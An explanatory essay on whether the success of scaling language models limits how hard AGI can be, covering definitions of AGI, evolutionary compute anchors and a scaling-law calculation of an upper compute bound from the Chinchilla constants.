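# Whether the success of scaling language models limits how hard AGI can be, and what that means for preparing society

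## What is scaled, what AGI means and how difficulty is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2018, developers have improved these models mostly by making them larger and training them with more text and more computation, which is called scaling. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work.

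Some people argue that the success of scaling limits how hard AGI can be. If larger language models eventually amount to AGI, then AGI can cost no more than those models, however little anyone understands about intelligence. If developers could afford that cost soon, governments and researchers would have less time to prepare. Others reply that language models may stop short of AGI because of obstacles nobody has yet identified. Some of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "scaling", "AGI" and "hard" in several senses.

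### Three ways to spend computation

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. An algorithm compares the prediction with what came next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The average error is called the loss. The network learns some grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help with the prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

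Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. New abilities came from doing roughly the same thing at larger sizes, not from scientific breakthroughs, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that describe how the loss falls as the inputs grow.

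A pretrained model continues text, but the continuation may not answer a question correctly or finish a job, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes outputs like those that scored well more likely. Sometimes the score comes from people's preferences among answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, so the model can practise on enormous numbers of problems without a human judge.

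Developers can also spend computation after training, each time someone uses the model. This is called test-time compute, or inference scaling. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference these steps make with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and gave a justification. A reasoning model compared a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

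"Scaling" now covers all of this, so a claim about scaling can be true of pretraining but false of the rest. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI used one pretrained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months the gains came from later training. A claim during those months that scaling had stalled could have been true of OpenAI's pretraining, even though its models were still improving.

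Reinforcement learning also improves scores less than test-time compute does for the same increase in computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord compared the two using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a hard school mathematics competition, 100 times more computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Scores rise in a nearly straight line with each tenfold increase, but the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so a gain that takes 100 times more computation per answer takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord also made what he calls an educated guess that matching a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining, would take about 1,000 times more computation per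 answer or a million times more reinforcement learning.

Ord argues that the gains of 2025 were impressive because spending on reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. When reinforcement learning made up 1% of the training bill, a tenfold increase added little to the total. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the whole bill by 5.5. Test-time compute has a different drawback, because the developer pays for it every time the model is used.

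*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, disputes how much of this will last. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no absolute numbers on the axis, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. The price of any fixed level of ability also falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. The figure of 10,000 is better read as a description of two early models than as a constant. Epoch AI does agree that when a model can solve a task at all, extra computation at the time of use often improves results more than extra reinforcement learning. Ord expected another jump or two from reinforcement learning while it still took little compute. Eleven months later, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated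 it*, judged that pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute were all still improving models, along with agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

### What counts as AGI

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He proposes the Einstein Test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test puts scaling at a disadvantage because the world had produced far less text by 1911 than a modern model trains on, so a system could fail for lack of training data rather than lack of ability.

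Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes two kinds of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have done, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He would consider minimal AGI reached once a system had passed all the typical tasks and teams of people with full access to its workings had searched for months without finding a weak point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" to mean roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. This is a looser definition than the one used by Hassabis, who heads the laboratory.

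Other definitions are based on economic work or human psychology. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording does not exclude physical work, so a system could match every office worker and still fall short because it lacks a capable robot body. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts human psychological tests for ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. It gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, and finds the worst deficit in long-term memory storage. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a model that cannot store memories can score at most 90%, however well it does on the other nine.

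Some people think AGI has already arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, said so of models much weaker than today's. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) agreed in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objected that they had redefined the term and mistaken success at individual tasks for intelligence as a whole. In July 2026, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson remarked that present systems already qualify as AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks machines need to learn models of the physical world, replied that the "G" is nonsense. He has long held that human intelligence is itself specialised. On that view, "general" intelligence isn't something a developer could reach, so a limit on how hard it is to reach would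 be meaningless.

Reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much depends on the choice of definition. After its release in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition. If Huang and Brockman are right, the difficulty of AGI is at most what OpenAI and its predecessors spent, so its upper bound is already known. Hassabis, speaking in October with Astra already on sale, still put AGI two to three years away. By his standard, AGI will take more spending, and it is still sensible to ask how much.

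Agreeing on a test would not settle everything either, because scores can depend on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the organisers' standard set-up, and 99.9% when the software preserved Astra's reasoning between requests. Below, "AGI" without qualification means roughly what Hassabis means by it, a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work.

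### Computation, ideas and years

If AGI in this sense is still to come, its difficulty may mean how much computation it needs and what that computation would cost, how many new ideas it needs, or when it will arrive.

The same number of FLOP achieves more every year, which complicates what looks like the easiest measure, computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends: chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on chips grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Each factor is uncertain, and one estimate they cite puts algorithmic gains alone at sixfold a year. Meanwhile, the dollar cost of a fixed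 workload falls. If it falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. The price of a single training run is also a poor guide to the cost of reaching it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that developers use most of their research computation for things other than the final run.

Ideas are harder to count. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all language models use. A forecast in effective compute therefore already assumes a steady supply of small ideas. Reasoning models are harder to classify. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and one can call its use on chains of thought more of the same. But in January 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who chaired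 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. People can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether the progress since GPT-1 needed at least one new idea or only scale, depending on whether they count this advance as a new idea.

A limit on how much computation AGI needs gives a date only when combined with a growth rate. Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute and no breakthrough. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching that level takes four years. If spending stops growing while chips and algorithms keep improving, effective compute grows 4.5 times a year and it takes about six years. If algorithms also stop improving and the only gains come from cheaper chips, it takes about 23 years. Spending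 growth could plausibly slow. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computation faster than the world as a whole, which they cannot do for long once they hold a large share of it. After that, their growth depends on total production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

The amount of computation AGI needs is even less closely tied to the new ideas it needs. A human brain learns on less power than a light bulb, so some method of learning must need little power, but this does not show what the method is or when somebody will find it. AGI might also need no new ideas but more computation than the world can build this century. Or it might need five new ideas and arrive in three years, if thousands of researchers with AI assistants find them quickly. Showing that AGI needs at most a certain number of FLOP is therefore useful, but any claim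 about the year it will arrive needs a separate argument.

As of December 2026, the best models do work that would have convinced many people ten years ago that AGI had arrived. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month earlier, AI produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow that, in Todd's words, "seems to have" solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and has found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and drafted repairs. In April, models passed an 80% success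 rate on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, a level that most forecasters had expected at the end of the year. Todd, who collected those forecasts, sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

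## The argument that a working route limits the difficulty

Nobody has yet built AGI in Hassabis's sense, so nobody knows what it costs. People can still try to say what it costs at most. Developers have improved language models for eight years by a method that they can describe and price, and the argument from scaling uses that method to set a limit. Written out, it runs:

1. AGI costs no more than the cheapest route to it.
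2. Scaling language models is a route to it.
3. Following that route to the end would cost at most some amount c, which people can estimate.
4. Therefore, AGI costs at most c.

The first premise is true by the definition of "cheapest". If one road crosses a mountain range and the toll is €50, then crossing costs at most €50. There may be a free tunnel that nobody has mapped, but finding it could only lower that limit. The premise requires counting the effort of finding a route as well as the effort of following it, so the brain's low power use doesn't by itself make AGI easy to build.

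The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that scaling language models will lead all the way to AGI. Proving this requires someone to build AGI that way. The limit on difficulty would then be certain, but too late to help anyone prepare. Until then, the premise is a forecast about scaling beyond what anyone has tried.

Doubting that a route works is different from doubting that anyone will pay for it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes a story that the physicist Edward Teller told about the atomic bomb. In 1939 Niels Bohr said that nobody could separate the rare kind of uranium the bomb needed without turning the country into a gigantic factory. When Bohr came to Los Alamos years later, he told Teller that the Americans had done just that. Bohr had doubted that anyone would pay for the work, but the government did. Developers of language models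 can afford the next round of scaling, and the main doubt is whether scaling leads to AGI.

An estimate of c has to assume the second premise. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) explicitly assumed that "scale is all you need" to build a system that could do many remote jobs better than an average worker, then estimated what the scale would cost. A larger model also needs more text, so one that is ten times as large costs about 100 times as much to train. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, he got $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion. He thought that a system costing more than $100 billion might never get built, so whether the limit was affordable depended on which of these sizes was needed. Barak himself expected AGI to take more than scale. His estimates also use 2022 prices, and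 $50 billion, which looked extravagant then, is now about a twentieth of what companies invest in AI each year.

### A minimum chance instead of a proof

Since nobody can prove the second premise in advance, it makes more sense to give it a probability. Let C be the cost of AGI by its cheapest route, and S its cost by scaling, with S infinite if scaling never gets there. Then for any amount c,

P(C ≤ c) ≥ P(S ≤ c).

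The chance that AGI costs at most c is at least as high as the chance that scaling reaches it for at most c, because if scaling reaches AGI for that amount, then AGI costs no more than that.

The right-hand side is the chance that scaling works, multiplied by the chance that it costs no more than c if it works. If somebody thinks scaling has a 60% chance of working and, if it does, a 50% chance of costing under $1 trillion, they must give AGI at least a 30% chance of costing under $1 trillion. Other routes add to this chance. If some other method has a 20% chance of producing AGI for under $1 trillion in the cases where scaling doesn't, the total is 44%. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the extra chance is substantial even over the next three to five years.

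The probability that scaling works is only a minimum for the probability that AGI is easy to build. Somebody who gives scaling a 5% chance has only a weak reason to expect AGI to be easy, but no reason to think there is a 95% chance that it is hard. The minimum can also fall. If the next few models disappoint, 30% may become 10%, whereas if a route had already led to AGI, later disappointments wouldn't change the fact that it works.

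### What the brain and evolution prove

Before language models, people who argued that the difficulty of AGI was limited pointed to the brain, which shows that some arrangement of matter can do human cognitive work. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. But people had watched birds for thousands of years before the first aeroplane flew in 1903, and birds gave them no way to predict that date. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, takes the brain as evidence for a fairly simple, undiscovered method that would use computation far more efficiently than language models do. If he is right, an AGI could run on less computation than scaling would require, but the effort needed to build it would depend on how long the discovery takes, and the existence of brains doesn't settle that.

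Evolution provides a stronger argument because it has already produced human intelligence. It did so without foresight, through variation and selection, so a fast enough computer that repeated the process should produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes this argument from a looser one, which holds that because a blind process succeeded, the problem can't be extremely hard, and so clever engineers will probably solve it before long. The looser argument needs some independent reason to trust the engineers. To use the first argument, we need an estimate of how much computation it would take to repeat evolution.

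Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. They start from about 10¹⁹ living insects (a 1 followed by 19 zeros) and assume each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to account for all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second in a very simple model and over a million in a realistic one. The most detailed models need thousands of times more than the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together could need 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the simple one. They conclude that the computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Their inputs multiply to about 10³⁴ at the low end, so the 10³¹ looks like a mistake.

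Later estimates give a total for the computation evolution used. In her Bio Anchors forecast, which Epoch AI describes as treating computation as a key bottleneck, Ajeya Cotra multiplied 10²⁵ FLOP a second by about 300 million years to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects the objections to this figure. One alternative, by Ege Erdil, leaves out neurons and calculates how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could power at the greatest efficiency physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this assumed far more efficiency than nature achieves, so they substituted the efficiency of a human brain or body.

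| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons over a billion years, from crude to detailed models | about 3×10³⁸ to 3×10⁵¹ | Shulman and Bostrom, converted to a total |
| All neurons, with one set of assumptions | 10⁴¹ | Cotra |
| Sunlight, at the physical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ | Erdil |
| Sunlight, at the efficiency of a brain | 6×10⁴⁰ | Ahuja and Schmidt |
| Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human body | 2×10⁴⁰ | Ahuja and Schmidt |
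| The whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ | collected by Ahuja and Schmidt |

The last row answers an objection from Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Animals evolved in an environment, which a simulation of only their neurons leaves out. Sempere didn't know how large the error was, but thought it could be many orders of magnitude. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* likewise argues that Cotra's limit may be vastly too low. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this objection and doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature closely. Programs already learn in games and in symbolic mathematics, which take little computation to simulate. Their reply seems right about the 10⁶⁰, but it weakens the claim to have a completed route, because evolution succeeded in the real world and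 nobody has shown that it would succeed in an artificial one that takes little computation to simulate.

Even if one accepts the limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP, the date of AGI remains very uncertain. Suppose that a developer can buy 10²⁷ FLOP today for $1 billion. The limit is 10¹⁴ times that amount. If computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year and nothing else changes, reaching the limit takes about 80 years. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, it takes 14 years. But part of that faster growth comes from spending 2.5 times as much each year, so by then the one training run would cost several times what the whole world produces in a year.

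On the other side, most of evolution's work did not go towards producing intelligence. Evolution also selected for immune systems and fast breeding, and it kept producing the same lethal mutations. Engineers could avoid much of this, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 would bring 10⁴¹ operations down to 10¹⁶, which a single data-centre chip from 2022 could perform in about half a minute. The limit is therefore consistent both with AGI being a century away and with the hardware having been sufficient for years.

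*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* derives a latest date by assuming that computation is the main bottleneck and that AI labs will not be much less efficient than nature at turning computation into intelligence. The efficiency assumption restates the second premise.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Another problem with treating evolution as a route that works is that we can't tell from our own existence how much luck it needed. Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, to use Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case. Everybody who asks the question lives on a planet where it developed, so they would see the same thing either way, which is called an observation selection effect. If extraordinary luck was needed, a computer that repeated the Earth's history once would almost certainly fail, and the computation needed would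 have to include all the other planets where intelligence didn't develop. Ahuja and Schmidt record an estimate that this could raise Cotra's figure by up to a factor of a million, to 10⁴⁷.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the people who exist. Everyone is in one of those rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for the outcome with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. The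 two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

Applied to planets, the self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution produces far more observers like us. This conclusion requires almost no biological evidence. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly does, which many people find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that people evolved is not evidence either way, so one has to look at the details.

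Some evidence suggests that parts of evolution's route to intelligence were easy. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory and tool use independently of us. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. Selection effects can't explain these cases, since we would be here whether or not octopuses were intelligent. But the cases don't show whether an octopus's kind of intelligence could ever grow into ours. They also don't show that neurons evolve easily, since the wormlike ancestor already had them, and Shulman and Bostrom count neurons as having evolved only once.

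The timing of evolution is further evidence. Suppose many people each have an hour to pick five locks, and you hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock normally takes a million years, the successful pickers will have opened it in a fraction of an hour. The hard locks will all seem to have taken about the same time, and about as much time will be left at the end. In this model, improbable steps in evolution would be spaced the same way. People appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and it may stay habitable for another billion, so the model allows only a handful of such steps. It also makes it unlikely that more than one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If so, the difference between an ape's brain and ours probably didn't take a long run of luck.

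Biologists and Earth scientists still disagree about the hard-steps model. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps, and that people appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become fit for complex life. They don't claim to have refuted the older model. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a version in which each step can set off changes that last hundreds of millions of years, and finds two or three hard steps on the way to humans. Even two hard steps could make that outcome very unlikely, so it remains unsettled whether evolution is a reliable route.

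The evidence from language models doesn't have this problem, because people would have been around to notice if GPT-4 had turned out no better than GPT-3. Its weakness is that nobody has reached AGI by scaling language models.

### From prosaic AGI to a bigger internet

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued in 2016 that AGI might need no fundamental discovery. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that could replicate human behaviour without its builders having learned anything qualitatively new about how intelligence works. He gave it a chance of more than 10%, partly because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well for 30 years against methods that required someone to understand thinking. He was arguing about feasibility and did not estimate c. He was also writing before the transformer, and expected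 reinforcement learning to be the main method. By definition, people get prosaic AGI if no unknown obstacle stands in the way, so his 10% was also a minimum for the chance that there is no such obstacle.

Four years later, Gwern had something to measure in GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and had learned to do new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had designed it to. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once people have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms for each part of a mammalian brain, and scale then helps each part.

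Gwern expected so much from text prediction because the easy ways to improve run out. One can measure a model's error in bits per character, the amount of information it still lacks about each next character. Guessing at random gives an error of 8 bits. Knowing which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and knowing which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7. The remaining gap between a good model and a person is tiny in bits, and always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character. But the gap includes cases where the model has to know that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, or work out what a dinner guest is scheming. Gwern reasoned that a model that predicted as well as people would have to understand such things.

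He also gave reasons this might fail. Learning the hard parts might take more text than exists, models 100 orders of magnitude larger, or a different architecture. He could extrapolate the loss of a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, but he knew of nobody who could say what that model would be able to do.

Joar Skalse, in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, restates the reasoning as two claims, that solving next-word prediction would solve every other AI problem and that models are on course to reach human level at it. But models seem to have passed people at predicting the next word some time ago, and AGI in Hassabis's sense didn't follow. A defender can answer that the loss is an average, so a model may beat people on names, facts and style and still do worse in the rare places that need reasoning. This answer preserves the hypothesis, but human-level loss then no longer marks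 the point at which AGI should appear, and the third premise needs another basis for its number.

Events since 2020 have favored Gwern, who wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* two years later that the hypothesis was holding up. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that GPT-3's successors would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, which is hard to maintain now that OpenAI's AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But developers got there by adding reinforcement learning and long chains of thought to pretraining, and whether this counts as following the same route depends on how broadly the route is defined. A broad definition makes the second premise more likely to be true but the third harder to establish, because it is hard to estimate the difficulty of a route that includes whatever researchers add next.

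In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic estimates that a model would need about 10³⁵ FLOP to write a scientific paper reliably, and that training it would take 100,000 times more data than developers seem to have. A few doublings in efficiency wouldn't be nearly enough. The believer finds it astonishing that, by the sceptic's own account, a program whose basic structure fits in a few hundred lines would have produced a human-level mind if the internet had been much bigger. The believer concludes that the hard part is done and that developers now need to find a substitute for the missing text, perhaps by letting models practise on problems and learn from their own successes. The believer also thinks developers could scale up GPT-4 another 10,000 times before spending 1% of world output.

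The reply works against anyone who grants that more data would be enough, because they already accept that no new idea is needed. But knowing what is missing doesn't limit how hard it is to get. Patel himself mentions fusion power, which is possible in theory but has proved extremely hard in practice. His sceptic also doesn't grant that more data would be enough. Models had read the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, yet one that knew the name of Tom Cruise's mother could still fail to name her son. To the sceptic, this suggested that models weren't generalising at all, in which case more data wouldn't lead to AGI.

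Later events favour the believer on one point, which is whether reinforcement learning can increase a model's underlying abilities. The sceptic said nobody had shown that it could do more than bring out what was already there. OpenAI made 18 months of gains on a single pretrained model through later training, and the best models now complete most three-hour software tasks, whereas in Patel's dialogue GPT-4 solves 1.7% of a set of real programming problems. This is good evidence that practice can substitute for text where a computer can check the answers, but weaker evidence about work that nobody can score automatically.

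Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right. Anyone who accepts his 70% must, by the inequality above, put the probability of AGI by 2040 at 70% or higher, since some other method could succeed if scaling fails.

### Limits, best estimates and ceilings

An upper limit on difficulty is the hardest AGI could be, while a best estimate is how hard one expects it to be. People easily confuse the two. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*, Cotra thought AGI might well come from many interacting projects, much as the Industrial Revolution did, but she modelled a single enormous training run because it seemed a useful upper limit. She then saw reasons why it might be a lower limit instead, so she compromised and treated it as a central estimate. That is a defensible way to forecast,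 but a date calculated from a central estimate is no longer the latest date by which AGI should arrive.

The "limits" of language models can also mean a ceiling on what such models can ever do. If that ceiling is below AGI, the second premise is false and the success of scaling doesn't limit how hard AGI can be, though AGI might still turn out to be easy by another route. If there is no such ceiling, scaling to AGI could still take an absurd amount of resources, as in Gwern's worry about 100 orders of magnitude. Patel's sceptic raises both problems. Running out of text makes scaling harder, while the comparison to an aeroplane that can't reach the moon implies a ceiling.

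Even a firm limit on the cost of building AGI would not limit the cost of using it. By Boaz Barak's 2022 figures, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have cost $100 to $1,000 an hour to do one person's work, and few employers would have paid the higher amount. If the price of a given level of ability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, $1,000 an hour would fall to $10 in two to three years.

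## Calculating a compute limit from scaling laws

The argument from scaling needs a value for c, the most compute that the route could require. A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text, but it doesn't specify what loss an AGI would have. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to work this out, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They ask how much of a model's writing an expert must read before noticing that no human wrote it. If the expert can finish a scientific paper without noticing, Barnett and Besiroglu count the model as able to do a scientist's work. Their target was "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could do that by automating science alone, so the target is somewhat easier than AGI in Hassabis's sense.

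### From loss to a convincing text

The calculation starts from a scaling law by a DeepMind team. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, with published values of E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which is called the irreducible loss. It exists because nobody can be sure of the next word in a novel, however much they have read.

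The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats per token (one nat is 1.44 bits). Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so one can also work out which model size and amount of text give the lowest loss for any compute budget.

Barnett and Besiroglu next use a result from information theory. A model's loss L on human text is the sum of the text's entropy E, which measures how unpredictable the text is in itself, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The gap g = L − E is therefore the model's KL divergence from human text. For Chinchilla, g is about 0.25 nats per token.

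This gap determines how quickly a perfect judge could identify the model. Such a judge knows exactly how likely a human and the model are to write each next token, and starts with even odds. If the model is twice as likely as a human to write a token, seeing that token doubles the odds that the model is the author. Some tokens favour the wrong author, but on average the logarithm of the odds moves towards the truth by about g per token. The judge is 90% confident when the odds reach 9 to 1, which requires the logarithm to move by ln 9, or 2.20. One time in ten the odds will reach 9 to 1 for the wrong author, so the average movement towards the truth is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.20 = 1.76. A perfect judge therefore needs about 1.76/g tokens on average, which for Chinchilla is seven.

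That result relies on two approximations. The gap measures the judge's progress on text written by a human. Progress on the model's text is slightly different, though Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, notes that the two are close when the model resembles a human. Barnett and Besiroglu also treat language as stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout and one long enough text shows all its patterns. Real language has neither property, but without these assumptions the average per token might not converge.

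No real reader knows all those probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert draws the same conclusions as the perfect judge but needs s times as many tokens, and they call s the slowdown factor. With a slowdown factor of 50, an expert would need about 360 tokens to identify Chinchilla.

It remains to choose k, the length of text over which the model has to pass. The paper illustrates this with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program probably plays about as well as one, because most games end sooner. For science, Epoch AI used the length of a typical paper, which it put at about 5,600 tokens. The largest gap the model may have is then

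g = 1.76 × s/k.

### A worked example

Suppose the judge must be 90% confident, has a slowdown of 50 and reads 10,000 tokens. The gap can then be at most 1.76 × 50/10,000 = 0.0088 nats per token, about 1/28 of Chinchilla's gap.

Reaching this gap takes the least compute when the model-size term of the formula makes up β/(α + β) of it and the data term makes up the rest. With the 2022 constants, 0.0040 comes from size and 0.0048 from data. Solving A/N^α = 0.0040 gives the number of parameters, solving B/D^β = 0.0048 gives the number of tokens, and six times their product gives the training compute.

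In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI reported a mistake in the constants. They recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the same formula. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The table repeats the example with both sets of constants.

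| | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Parameters needed | 5.4×10¹⁴ | 2.9×10¹⁴ |
| Tokens needed | 4.1×10¹⁷ | 3.5×10¹⁵ |
| Training compute | 1.3×10³³ FLOP | 6×10³⁰ FLOP |

The refit lowers the compute estimate by a factor of about 200. Rounding accounts for only a factor of two, since the unrounded 2022 constants give 7×10³² FLOP. The rest comes from the fitting program stopping early. Nearly all of the difference is in the amount of training text, because the 2022 constants imply 115 times as many tokens as the refit but less than twice as many parameters.

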